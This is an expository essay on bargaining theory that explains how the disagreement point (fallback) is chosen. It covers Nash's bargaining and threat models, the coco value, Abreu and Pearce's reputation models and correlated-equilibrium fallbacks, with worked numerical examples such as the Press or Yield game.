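# Agreeing on the disagreement point before bargaining begins

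## What a disagreement point is and why it may itself need agreement

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that two parties receive if they fail to reach a deal. The outcome that yields those payoffs is commonly called the fallback. For example, a homeowner who turns down every bid keeps the house, and a union and a firm that cannot agree on a wage may end up in a strike. The fallback matters even when talks succeed, because a sensible party won't accept a deal worse than its fallback, and a party with a good fallback can hold out for more.

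Theorists usually take the disagreement point as given. This is harmless in the house example, but in the strike example it obscures how the payoffs depend on how long the workers stay out, whether the firm hires replacements, and what each side expects of the other. The union and the firm may then have to agree on both the wage and what they will do if they can't settle on one. Agreeing on this fallback is a second-order coordination problem, and it can be as contentious as the deal itself because whoever gets the better fallback tends to get the better deal.

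### The bargaining problem

The standard model comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash considered two people who could collaborate in more than one way and asked how much each should expect to get from it. The model consists of a feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs the two could reach by agreement, and a disagreement point $d = (d_1, d_2)$, which gives the payoff each receives if they don't agree. Payoffs are utilities, which are numbers representing a person's preferences, scaled so that a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

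Theorists normally assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning roughly that it has no dents. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, gives the usual reason. If the parties could agree on either of two deals, they could also agree to choose between them by coin toss, which gives expected payoffs halfway between those of the two deals. The Pareto frontier is the part of the set's edge where neither party can gain without the other losing.

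Nash did not model offers and counteroffers in this paper. He listed properties that a reasonable answer should have:

- The bargainers leave no joint gains on the table, so the settlement (the deal they reach if bargaining succeeds) lies on the Pareto frontier.
- If their positions are exactly alike, they get the same. This is where Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill comes in.
- Measuring one person's utility in different units changes nothing.
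- Deleting deals that the parties would have passed over anyway does not change the deal they choose.

Exactly one rule has all these properties. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome $(x_1, x_2)$, no worse than disagreement for either party, that maximises the product of the two gains:

$$(x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$$

The proof starts by choosing units so that disagreement is at (0,0) and the outcome with the largest product of payoffs is at (1,1). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1,1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1,1). So the feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line where payoffs add up to 2. If the square were the feasible set, the first two properties would pick out (1,1). Shrinking the square to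 the actual feasible set removes only outcomes that were not chosen, so (1,1) is still the solution.

In Nash's own example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter a few possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's numbers, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If they fail to agree, each goes home with what he brought, and nobody has to negotiate that outcome. Nash restricted the paper to what he called "the simpler case", in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) took up the harder case, in which each side can threaten the other.

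Nash found that when utility is roughly proportional to money and the parties can pay each other, his solution gives both the same money profit over disagreement. Each party therefore gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes the general product rule as an extension of this equal-gains rule to cases where utility does not transfer one for one.

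### Press or Yield

A small game shows what happens when the fallback depends on both parties' conduct. Two players each choose to Press or Yield. Pressing benefits a player if the other yields, but it is disastrous if both press. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 presses** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

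A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The two lopsided outcomes, (7,2) and (2,7), are equilibria because the player who presses already gets the best payoff in the game, and the player who yields would get 0 instead of 2 by pressing. Both players yielding is not an equilibrium, since either could press and get 7 instead of 6. Both pressing is not one either, since either could yield and get 2 instead of 0.

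In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Suppose player 2 presses with probability $p$. Player 1 gets $7(1-p)$ on average from pressing and $6(1-p) + 2p$ from yielding. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at $p = 1/3$. By symmetry, each player presses one time in three and expects a payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

Now suppose that the players could sign a contract instead of playing the game, and that the contract would give them 14 to divide as they like. If they do not sign, they play Press or Yield and live with the result. Player 1's share is $x_1$ and player 2 gets the rest, so the Nash solution maximises $(x_1 - d_1)(14 - x_1 - d_2)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

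$$x_1 = \frac{14 + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

and player 2 gets $(14 + d_2 - d_1)/2$. Take the fallback (7,2). It uses up 9 of the 14, the remaining 5 splits into 2.5 each, and the settlement is 9.5 for player 1 and 4.5 for player 2. The mirror-image fallback (2,7) reverses those numbers. Every symmetric fallback gives 7 each, whether it is the comfortable (6,6) or the ruinous (0,0).

So only the difference $d_1 - d_2$ affects the settlement, and each extra unit of it moves half a unit from player 2 to player 1. If the players were certain to sign, they would have no common interest in the choice of fallback, so no outsider could persuade them to accept one by showing that it was better for both. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, make the more general point that when players can pay each other, every two-person game splits into a zero-sum game, where one side's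 gain is the other's loss, and a team game, where both want the same thing. In Press or Yield, the outcome (7,2) splits into 4.5 for each player as a team and a transfer of 2.5 from player 2 to player 1.

The team part comes back in once the talks can fail. Breakdown is the event that bargaining fails and the parties carry out the fallback. Let it happen with probability $q$, for reasons outside either player's control, and suppose that the players otherwise settle as above. Player 1's expected payoff is then

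$$7(1-q) + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2} + q\,\frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

and player 2's is the same with the sign of the middle term flipped. The sum $d_1 + d_2$ now matters to both players, with a weight that depends on how likely breakdown is. At a 10% risk, raising the fallback from (0,0) to (5,5) adds 0.5 to what each can expect.

| Fallback | Settlement | Expected payoffs with a 10% chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
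| (7, 2) | 9.5, 4.5 | 9.25, 4.25 |
| (2, 7) | 4.5, 9.5 | 4.25, 9.25 |
| (14/3, 14/3) | 7, 7 | 6.77, 6.77 |
| (5, 5) | 7, 7 | 6.8, 6.8 |
| (6, 6) | 7, 7 | 6.9, 6.9 |
| (0, 0) | 7, 7 | 6.3, 6.3 |

The 10% figure is probably reasonable. Crawford reviews three experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and collaborators, in which pairs of people bargained over 100 lottery tickets and got nothing if they missed a deadline. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the treatment, even though everyone knew which divisions were possible. A laboratory deadline is a special setting, but those failures are hard to reconcile with a theory in which rational bargainers always agree.

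Even so, the table shows that at a 10% risk of breakdown, the choice between (7,2) and (2,7) is worth 5 to each player, while the difference between the best and worst symmetric fallbacks is worth only 0.6. On these payoffs, player 2 would rather have (0,0) than (7,2) as the fallback as long as the chance of breakdown is below 5/9, even though (0,0) is worse for player 2 if the talks fail. But player 1 might not believe that player 2 would really press back, since doing so would lower player 2's payoff by 2.

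### Why the fallback may be open

The first reason is that the players still have to play Press or Yield after breakdown, and that game has three equilibria. Player 1 can point to (7,2) and correctly argue that if both expect it, neither has a reason to do anything else. Player 2 can make the same argument for (2,7). If each enters the talks expecting its preferred equilibrium, each feels entitled to 9.5, and together they demand 19 from a contract worth 14. If the talks then collapse and both act on those expectations, both press and get nothing.

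The payoffs alone do not settle which outcome to use. Narahari lists several ways of getting a disagreement point out of a game, and they disagree in this one:

- One is to give each player its minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the other side can hold it. Here that is 2 each, because a player facing certain pressure can always yield. The settlement would be 7 each. But no single round of play gives both players 2 at once, so this is a bookkeeping device more than a forecast.
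- Another is to use a "focal" Nash equilibrium, one that circumstances outside the game make the natural choice. If that is (7,2), the settlement is 9.5 and 4.5.
- A third is to derive the point from rational threats, along the lines of Nash's 1953 paper.

*Learning Equilibria of a Stochastic Game on Gaussian Interference Channels* (2015), an engineering paper about users whose transmissions interfere with each other, describes choosing the disagreement outcome as a major problem in applying Nash bargaining, and reports that an equilibrium is the more common choice. That convention is sensible for an engineer who designs the whole system, but it is less help to two parties with opposed interests and several equilibria to choose from. Allowing correlated equilibria, in which a random device gives each player a recommendation that the player has reason to follow, would add more candidates,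 including the (5,5) in the table.

The difficulty is greatest when the parties never bargain. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how agents in distant parts of the universe, who can never communicate, might still cooperate because each one's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. Treutlein models their compromise as a bargaining problem, but since there are no talks that could fail, it is unclear what "no compromise" would mean. He considers both the Nash equilibrium and the threat point (the result when each side picks its fallback action to improve its own settlement) for the disagreement point, and leaves the question as an important one for future work.

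The second, more mundane reason is that the parties' lives go on during and after the talks, and what each gets outside the talks depends on how both behave in them. Negotiation teachers often explain a party's BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", as what it can do without the other side. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, argues that this is misleading for the many negotiators who will still be dealing with each other afterwards. Sebenius's examples include a reasonably content married couple, a sole supplier whose customer is the only source of a profitable product, and a dockworkers' union facing West Coast shippers. All of them could leave. The couple could divorce, and the shippers could send cargo through the Panama Canal. But if they fail to agree, the likely result is that the same relationship continues on worse terms, and each side's alternative depends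 on the other's.

Moves during the talks can also shift both fallbacks. In one of Sebenius's examples, a company facing a stubborn opponent hires expensive lawyers and files suit in a favourable court, which may improve its no-deal position and worsen the opponent's. Sebenius calls this kind of refusal a "no to re-set", in contrast to a tactical no, which aims at a better offer, and a final no. Under the settlement formula, if a lawsuit lowers player 1's fallback by one unit and player 2's by three, player 1's settlement rises by one unit, but both players are worse off if the talks then fail.

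Economists who study families have disagreed about which fallback to use. The early models used divorce. Pollak (2005), in *Bargaining Power in Marriage*, doubts that a couple settles what to have for dinner by threatening to divorce, and notes that England and Wales had fewer than 1,000 divorces a year until the First World War. The alternative is that the spouses stay married but stop cooperating, which another economist, quoted by Pollak, describes as "harsh words and burnt toast". Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, model this as an equilibrium in which each spouse retreats into a traditional gender role. With this fallback, paying a cash benefit to the mother rather than the father can change how an existing couple in their model divides its resources, even if neither spouse is thinking of leaving.

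When players keep interacting after they disagree, their fallback can have several equilibria, and the disagreement point depends on which one they expect. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus worth 1 per period. After every rejected offer, they play one round of a separate "disagreement game" before the next offer. In one example, that game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives both players 0. If they always defect after a rejection, very patient players split the surplus almost evenly. In another equilibrium, whenever player 2 rejects an offer, player 1 cooperates and loses 0.2 while player 2 defects and gains 0.6, and player 2 then makes up player 1's loss in the next proposal. This makes rejecting attractive to player 2, and player 1's share falls towards 0.3. The surplus and the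 available options are the same in both equilibria, so the shares differ only because the players expect different behavior after a rejection.

Which payoffs belong in the disagreement point also depends on what pushes the parties to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare a model where bargainers are impatient with one where the talks might collapse. Both models approach the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but a modeller has to pick the disagreement point that fits the kind of pressure. If a union is impatient, the relevant payoffs are what it receives during the dispute, such as strike pay, whereas if it fears the plant will close, they are what it would receive after closure.

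Some negotiations avoid this trouble. Suppose player 1 has an offer from a third party worth 5, player 2 has one worth 3, and neither can affect the other's. The disagreement point is (5,3), the settlement is 8 and 6, and the players have nothing else to agree on. They might lie about their offers, but that is a problem of information. The trouble is also absent if the parties will interact after a failure but only one pattern of conduct can last, as in Busch and Wen's second example. The player who cooperates alone loses 1.1 and the defector gains only 0.9, too little to cover the compensation, so the players can sustain only mutual defection after a rejection, and the agreement is unique. Finally, if all the candidate fallbacks are symmetric and breakdown is impossible, the players can leave the choice open. In the Press or Yield example, they would then get 7 each whichever fallback applied.

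### Mediators, arbitrators and courts

Whether an outsider could settle this depends on the outsider's powers. A mediator helps and recommends. The *Draft guidelines on mediation* from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, describe a third person who assists the parties in reaching an amicable settlement. An arbitrator can impose an outcome. A court, in the sense relevant to bargaining theory, enforces the parties' promises to each other but lets them decide what to promise.

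*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two disputants who each know privately whether they are strong or weak, and who destroy part of what they are fighting over if they go to war. Sovereign states usually cannot use an arbitrator because they have no enforcer above them. But in the model, a mediator, who can only recommend a settlement, prevents war just as often as an arbitrator would. The mediator does this by keeping some of what it learns confidential. When one side is strong and the other weak, it still sometimes recommends an equal split. A strong disputant who receives that recommendation therefore cannot tell whether its opponent is weak, and has no reason to reject the proposal and fight.

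The result depends on a mediator who can commit to walking away in some cases. Hörner and colleagues concede that if this commitment is hard to enforce, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Their model also addresses a different problem, in which the payoffs from war follow from the two sides' strengths, but the sides lack information about those strengths. In Press or Yield, both players know everything and still have to choose among fallbacks. A mediator could recommend that player 1 press and player 2 yield, and each would have reason to comply if it expected the other to. But this recommendation would also give player 1 an extra 2.5 in the settlement, so player 2 might reasonably ask for a different mediator.

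The court is easier to overlook, because most bargaining theory takes it for granted. Nash's 1953 paper assumes that the parties can make enforceable agreements, and Pollak points out that cooperative models of the family do the same. Without that assumption, the parties can make only self-enforcing agreements, which each would choose to carry out. The assumption is doubtful for marriages, since American courts generally refuse to enforce bargains between spouses who are still together.

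In the Press or Yield example, player 1 can count on its 9.5 only if something, such as a court, enforces the contract worth 14. The same court might or might not enforce a promise about the fallback. If it does not, the only possible fallbacks are those the players would carry out after talks failed, which rules out (6,6) because each would be tempted to press. If it does, they could sign a preliminary contract to yield after a breakdown, and each would expect 6.9 at a 10% risk. But if player 1 expects the fallback to be (7,2) without this contract, its expected payoff is 9.25 and it will refuse to sign. Enforcement therefore makes more fallbacks possible, but the players still have to agree on one.

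## Theory: each side commits to its own threat

In Nash's 1953 model, each player commits in advance to what it will do if the talks fail. These two commitments together determine the fallback, so the players do not need to agree on one.

### Threats first, then demands

The model is a game with four steps:

1. Each player independently chooses a threat, which is an action (or a random mix of actions) that it must carry out if the talks fail.
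2. The players learn each other's threats. The payoffs from carrying out both threats are the disagreement point $d$.
3. Each player independently demands a payoff for itself.
4. If the two demands are compatible, each player gets what it demanded. If not, both carry out their threats.

To choose a threat sensibly, a player has to know what settlement each possible $d$ would lead to, but the demand stage alone does not determine this. In the Press or Yield example, the contract is worth 14 and the fallback is (0,0). Demands of 7 and 7 are an equilibrium, because a player who asks for more ruins the deal and one who asks for less gives money away. Demands of 10 and 4, or 13 and 1, are also equilibria for the same reason.

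Nash's way out was to make the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let $h$ be the probability that a pair of demands is compatible. It is 1 when the demands fit comfortably within the 14, and it falls smoothly and quickly towards 0 as their sum goes above that. Player 1 then expects

$$d_1 + (x_1 - d_1)\,h(x_1 + x_2)$$

If player 1 asks for slightly more, it gains a little whenever the deal survives, but it is also slightly more likely to lose its whole gain over the fallback. These two effects cancel at the best demand, so $h = (x_1 - d_1)\,|h'|$, where $h$ is the probability that the deal survives and $|h'|$ is how fast that probability falls as the demands rise. The same condition holds for player 2, with the same $h$ and $h'$, so the two players' gains over the fallback must be equal.

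Demands of 10 and 4 fail this test because player 1 has 10 to lose and player 2 has only 4. If player 1 finds a risk just worth taking, player 2 would want to increase it. As the uncertainty shrinks, the sum of the demands approaches 14, and each player gets its fallback plus half of what is left. If the frontier is curved, the same reasoning leads to the Nash solution.

This argument assumes a particular kind of uncertainty that both players face equally. Nash also suggested a way to choose among the equilibria but did not pursue it. Abreu and Pearce (2015) formalise this suggestion in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* and argue that it gives the solution a more solid foundation.

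### Why two players can choose threats separately

Once the players know how each fallback translates into a settlement, they can treat the choice of threats as a game in its own right. In Press or Yield, player 1's settlement is $7 + (d_1 - d_2)/2$, so the threats lead to these settlements:

| | Player 2 threatens to yield | Player 2 threatens to press |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 threatens to yield** | 7, 7 | 4.5, 9.5 |
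| **Player 1 threatens to press** | 9.5, 4.5 | 7, 7 |

A player gets 2.5 more by threatening to press, whatever the other player threatens. Both players therefore commit to Press, the fallback is (0,0), and they settle on 7 each. This differs from the game without a contract to bargain over, where a player's best action depended on what the other was going to do.

In other games the best threat may well depend on the other side's threat, but two players still have no coordination problem. Every settlement in the table lies on the Pareto frontier, so any change of threat that helps one player hurts the other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, call such a game strictly competitive, and it behaves like a zero-sum game. Nash showed that it has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same settlement.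 If player 1 has several equilibrium threats, any of them can be paired with any of player 2's, so neither player has to guess which one the other will choose. It also doesn't matter who commits first, but if the players had no contract and just played Press or Yield, whoever first committed to pressing would get 7 and leave the other with 2.

So with two players, binding threats remove the second-order coordination problem, but in this example they do so by making the worst outcome in the game the fallback. With a 10% risk of breakdown, each player expects 6.3, compared with 6.9 if they could have committed to yield.

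A risk of breakdown also means that the players' interests are no longer strictly opposed. In Press or Yield, this doesn't change the threats until the risk passes 5/9. Above that, a player facing a committed presser would rather commit to yielding. Both (7,2) and (2,7) are then equilibria of the threat game, so the players again have to agree on one. A risk that high is probably rare, but the uniqueness result relies on the players expecting to settle.

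Nash also derived the solution from axioms, without modelling the negotiation. To the properties he had used for a fixed disagreement point, he added two about threats, which Treutlein restates:

- Taking some threats away from a player cannot improve that player's result.
- There is some way to limit both players to a single threat each without improving player 1's result, and the same holds for player 2.

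Suppose player 1 would get $v$ in the equilibrium of the threat game. Removing all of player 1's threats except the equilibrium one cannot help player 1. Player 2 can then be limited to a single threat, chosen so that this doesn't help player 1 either. The fallback is now fixed, so the older axioms give the Nash solution. Player 1's equilibrium threat secures at least $v$ against any threat by player 2, and neither step improved player 1's result, so player 1 must get at least $v$ in the original game. The same argument applies to player 2. Since the equilibrium payoffs lie on the frontier, neither player can get more without the other getting less than their equilibrium payoff.

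### When threats leave one side worse off than no bargaining

The settlement is always at least as good for both players as the threat point. It need not be as good as what they would have got by never bargaining at all. Treutlein gives an example in which player 1 has two actions and player 2 has three:

| | Player 2 picks $a_1$ | Player 2 picks $a_2$ | Player 2 picks $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks $b_1$** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
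| **Player 1 picks $b_2$** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Player 1 does better with $b_2$ whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply is $a_2$. The only Nash equilibrium therefore gives payoffs of (3,3). The players can also agree on any cell of the table, or on a lottery between cells, but they can't pay each other. The Pareto frontier runs in straight lines from (2,5) to (4,4) and then to (5,2).

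If the fallback is the equilibrium, the Nash solution is (4,4), and each player gains 1. Now let the players commit to threats. Player 2 threatens $a_3$, which would cost it 1 compared with the equilibrium and would cost player 1 six. Player 1 can do no better than stay with $b_2$, since $b_1$ would lower its own fallback from −3 to −4. The threat point is (−3,2), and the solution maximises

$$(x_1 + 3)(x_2 - 2)$$

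On the stretch of frontier between (2,5) and (4,4), $x_1 = 12 - 2x_2$. Substituting this and setting the derivative to zero gives $x_2 = 4.75$ and $x_1 = 2.5$. The players can achieve this with a lottery that picks (2,5) three times in four and (4,4) otherwise. (Treutlein prints the solution as (5.5, 2.75), which are the gains over the threat point.)

Player 1 gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if the players simply played the game. It accepts because player 2's commitment has made 3 unavailable. If player 2 could still change its mind after bargaining broke down, it would go back to $a_2$, and player 1 would have good reason to reject 2.5.

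### The coco value and the reward for inventing harms

The threat solution has a simple formula when the players can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, derive it from the split into a team part and a zero-sum part described earlier. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the payoffs in the original game, player 1's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is

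$$\max \frac{u_1 + u_2}{2} \; + \; \operatorname{minmax} \frac{u_1 - u_2}{2}$$

The first term is half of the largest total the players can produce together. The second is what player 1 can secure in a game where each player tries to maximise its lead over the other. Player 2 gets the first term minus the second. For two-person games with side payments and no private information, the solutions that Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten had proposed separately all give this same value.

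In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. Vendor 1 makes $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 makes $2. If both vendors choose the same place, they split its customers.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

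The best total is 240, with vendor 1 at the airport and vendor 2 at the beach, so the team part gives them 120 each. In the competitive part both go to the beach, where vendor 2 earns 50 more than vendor 1, so half of that difference, 25, moves from vendor 1 to vendor 2. The coco value is therefore 95 for vendor 1 and 145 for vendor 2, which they reach if vendor 2 has the beach to itself and pays vendor 1 $55. Threat bargaining gives the same result, because the fallback is (50,100) and the vendors split the remaining 90 equally.

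Kalai and Kalai write mainly for an arbitrator, but they point out that two players who understand the formula could agree to the result themselves. That seems reasonable for the vendors, partly because neither threatens anything unusual. The beach is each vendor's more profitable location wherever the other goes, so the fallback is what would have happened anyway.

The formula looks much less benign if a player can take actions it would otherwise never want to take. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor (2022) objects that the coco value rewards players for inventing ways to hurt each other. Suppose player 1 finds an action that it is indifferent to but that player 2 would pay $1,000 to avoid. Player 2's fallback drops by $1,000 while player 1's stays the same, so player 1 can demand an extra $500 for not taking that action.

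If bargaining can break down, the incentive to invent a new harm is slightly weaker, but value is lost when threats are carried out. At a 10% risk of breakdown in the earlier model, the new harm raises player 1's expected payoff by $450 and lowers player 2's by $550. If player 2 then invents an equally bad harm, the settlement returns to its original terms, and both are $100 worse off on average. Each gains $450 from having its own harm available whatever the other does, so both have an incentive to invent one, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma even before counting the cost of inventing the harms.

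Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that having more actions never hurts a player, which is also one of Nash's. The counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one car happens to have no steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If that car did have a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that its driver swerve some of the time too. In Press or Yield, a player 1 who can only press might expect player 2 to yield after a breakdown, which gives the fallback (7,2) and a settlement of 9.5 for player 1. In Nash's model, player 2 would commit to pressing even against an opponent who cannot yield, and player 1's settlement would stay at 7. So the axiom is plausible if players can commit to threats that would hurt them to carry out, but doubtful if they will do only what is in their interest after a breakdown.

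Diffractor's deeper complaint is that a player makes such a threat only because it expects the other to give in. If negotiations sometimes fail, that player will wish it had committed to something else. Diffractor therefore prefers a fallback in which each side's action is its best response to the other's.

In the comments, one reader defends the threats, arguing that if players choose their policies in advance, a policy of pressing a threat after talks break down can be rational overall because it improves their results in the negotiations that succeed. This is true, but the policy gains them nothing against a player whose own policy is to refuse. Treutlein thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not measure their gains from a threatened outcome. He also notes that telling extortion from a fair trade requires assuming some default outcome, which makes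 this advice difficult to apply. Two parties who disagree about the default may also disagree about which of them is making a threat.

### Threats that nobody enforces

Nash's players cannot back out of their threats, so in Press or Yield both must press after the talks collapse. A court that enforces the settlement may not enforce a promise to carry out a threat, and several later models address how much of Nash's result holds without that enforcement.

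In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, the players repeat a game every period while they bargain, collecting its payoffs. Each has a standing demand, which the other can accept at any time, and a contract then fixes their payoffs for good. The contract is enforceable but the threats are not. If everyone is known to be rational, a folk theorem applies, meaning a very wide range of efficient divisions can occur in equilibrium.

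Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player is an obstinate type who announces a way of bargaining and sticks to it. One possible type always demands the settlement from Nash's threat model and carries out Nash's threat while it waits. Rational players imitate obstinate ones, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give in.

The outcome depends on how costly it is for each side to wait. Suppose player 1 is offering $y_2$, player 2 is demanding $x_2$, and player 2 gets $d_2$ per period in the meantime. Waiting costs player 2 the difference between $y_2$ and $d_2$, and it pays off if player 1 gives in first. For player 2 to be just willing to wait, player 1 must be expected to concede at the rate

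$$\lambda_1 = r\,\frac{y_2 - d_2}{x_2 - y_2}$$

where $r$ is the interest rate. The same number is the speed at which player 1 builds a reputation for obstinacy by not conceding. A player whose reputation grows more slowly has to make up for it by conceding at the very start with some probability. Player 1 can raise $\lambda_1$ by making a better offer or by taking an action that lowers $d_2$.

In a Press or Yield example, with payoffs and the contract both counted per period, player 1 demands 7 and presses, while player 2 demands 9 and presses. Then $\lambda_1 = 3.5r$ and $\lambda_2 = 2.5r$, so the more moderate player has the advantage. If each thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the other is truly obstinate, then by Abreu and Pearce's formula player 2 concedes immediately about 86% of the time. At one chance in a million, this rises to about 98%. If player 1 instead yielded while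 it waited, player 2 would have no reason to concede, because it would collect 7 a period by pressing, the same amount player 1 is offering.

As the chances that each player is obstinate shrink towards zero at comparable rates, the players' payoffs approach those in Nash's threat model. This holds even if some obstinate types follow complicated strategies that respond to the opponent. The result is impressive because the players carry out their threats without anyone forcing them to. It requires that the possible obstinate types include one that uses Nash's demand and threat, and that a court enforce the final contract. Without enforceable contracts, Abreu and Pearce note, folk theorems can survive even when players might be obstinate. In their 2015 paper, they apply the other selection argument to repeated games with contracts and again find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem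 than in Nash's one-shot model.

Other dynamic models are less favourable. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Bolt and Houba (1998) analysed alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, both with and without commitment to threats. The equilibria of both versions differed from those of the corresponding standard models. Bolt and Houba could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which they conclude were implicit in the original models.

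Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, study a more general version of Busch and Wen's model, in which the players choose their disagreement actions again after every rejected offer. In Treutlein's example, carrying out $a_3$ lowers player 2's payoff by one unit for a round. If doing so leads to a settlement worth 4.75 next round and backing down leads to one worth 4, player 2 will carry out the threat as long as it gives next round's payoffs more than about 57% of the total weight. So fairly patient players can make this threat credible if they have the right expectations. But other expectations can support other threats, and some of the resulting equilibria involve long delays or no agreement at all. Commitment in Nash's model therefore rules out these competing expectations, as well as making threats believable when carrying them out would hurt the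 player who made them.

### Three or more players

The argument for a unique settlement also depends on having only two players. With three, a threat that hurts player 3 can help both players 1 and 2, so those two share an interest in which threats they choose and may have to coordinate.

Suppose three players can share 30, and each gets 0 if they all do nothing after a breakdown. Players 1 and 2 can each prepare an attack on player 3. An attacker loses 1 by carrying out its attack, and player 3 loses 6 if both attack but nothing if only one does. As in the two-player case, each player's settlement is its fallback plus an equal share of what is left.

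| Threats | Fallback | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Only player 1 attacks | −1, 0, 0 | 9.33, 10.33, 10.33 |
| Both attack | −1, −1, −6 | 11.67, 11.67, 6.67 |

Neither player gains by being the only one to threaten an attack, or by being the only one not to. The threat game therefore has two equilibria, one where both threaten and one where neither does, and they lead to different settlements. If any two players could join against the third in this way, all three would have to worry about which pair forms. Treutlein expects a threat point to exist in his setting with more than two players, but warns that it might not be unique.

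The coco value has the same problem. Kalai and Kalai's method can split a game with any number of players into a team part and a zero-sum part, but the minmax value that solves the zero-sum part is defined only for two players. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) uses axioms to derive a value for any number of players, which equals the coco value when there are two. This value accounts for the players' ability to threaten each other, and an arbitrator could use it, but players who choose their threats separately would not necessarily arrive at it.

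In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a solution in which a group's threat restricts which settlements are acceptable but, unlike a disagreement point, is not subtracted from the payoffs. Even among solutions based on axioms, then, a threat's effect on the settlement depends on whether one player or a group makes it.

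## Theory: fallbacks the parties would actually carry out

If nothing holds the players to their threats, an alternative is to allow only fallbacks that each player would want to carry out after talks fail. Diffractor argues for this in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. With two players, this restriction ensures that neither gets less than it would have got by playing the same equilibrium without bargaining, a guarantee that Nash's threat model lacks. But the restriction often leaves several fallbacks to choose from.

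### Correlated equilibrium as the fallback

The simplest fallback of this kind is a Nash equilibrium, but Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium, because players who can carry out any joint plan when they agree can presumably carry out a joint plan when they don't. Also, any mixture of correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium, and one is easy to compute, while a Nash equilibrium can be very hard to compute.

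In a correlated equilibrium, a random device draws a pair of actions and tells each player only its own part. The plan is an equilibrium if each player does best by following its recommendation, given what that recommendation reveals about the other player's. Suppose that in Press or Yield the device tells both players to yield with probability 1/2, and picks each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability 1/4. Each player then expects

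$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 7 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 = 5.25$$

A player told to press knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A player is told to yield three times in four, and in two of those three cases the other player is also yielding. Obeying then gives $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 = 14/3$, and pressing gives $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 7 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = 14/3$. These are equal, so neither player can gain by disobeying either recommendation.

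The players' combined payoff can't be raised any further. A player told to yield will obey only if the other is at least half as likely to press as to yield, so both players can yield at most half the time. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) uses the same game and gives a plan that draws the three outcomes with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 5 each.

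With a 10% risk of breakdown, the 5.25 plan gives each player 6.825 overall, compared with 6.3 when both commit to pressing. The trouble is that there are many other correlated equilibria:

| Fallback plan | Fallback payoffs | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield half the time, each one-sided outcome a quarter | 5.25, 5.25 | 7, 7 |
| Each one-sided outcome two times in five, both press one time in five | 3.6, 3.6 | 7, 7 |
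| Player 1 presses and player 2 yields | 7, 2 | 9.5, 4.5 |
| Player 1 alone presses three times in four, player 2 alone otherwise | 5.75, 3.25 | 8.25, 5.75 |

The requirement rules out some fallbacks, including (6,6) and (0,0), but no settlements. Whatever the players do after a breakdown, their payoffs differ by at most 5, so player 1's settlement must lie between 4.5 and 9.5. Correlated equilibria can produce every settlement in that range.

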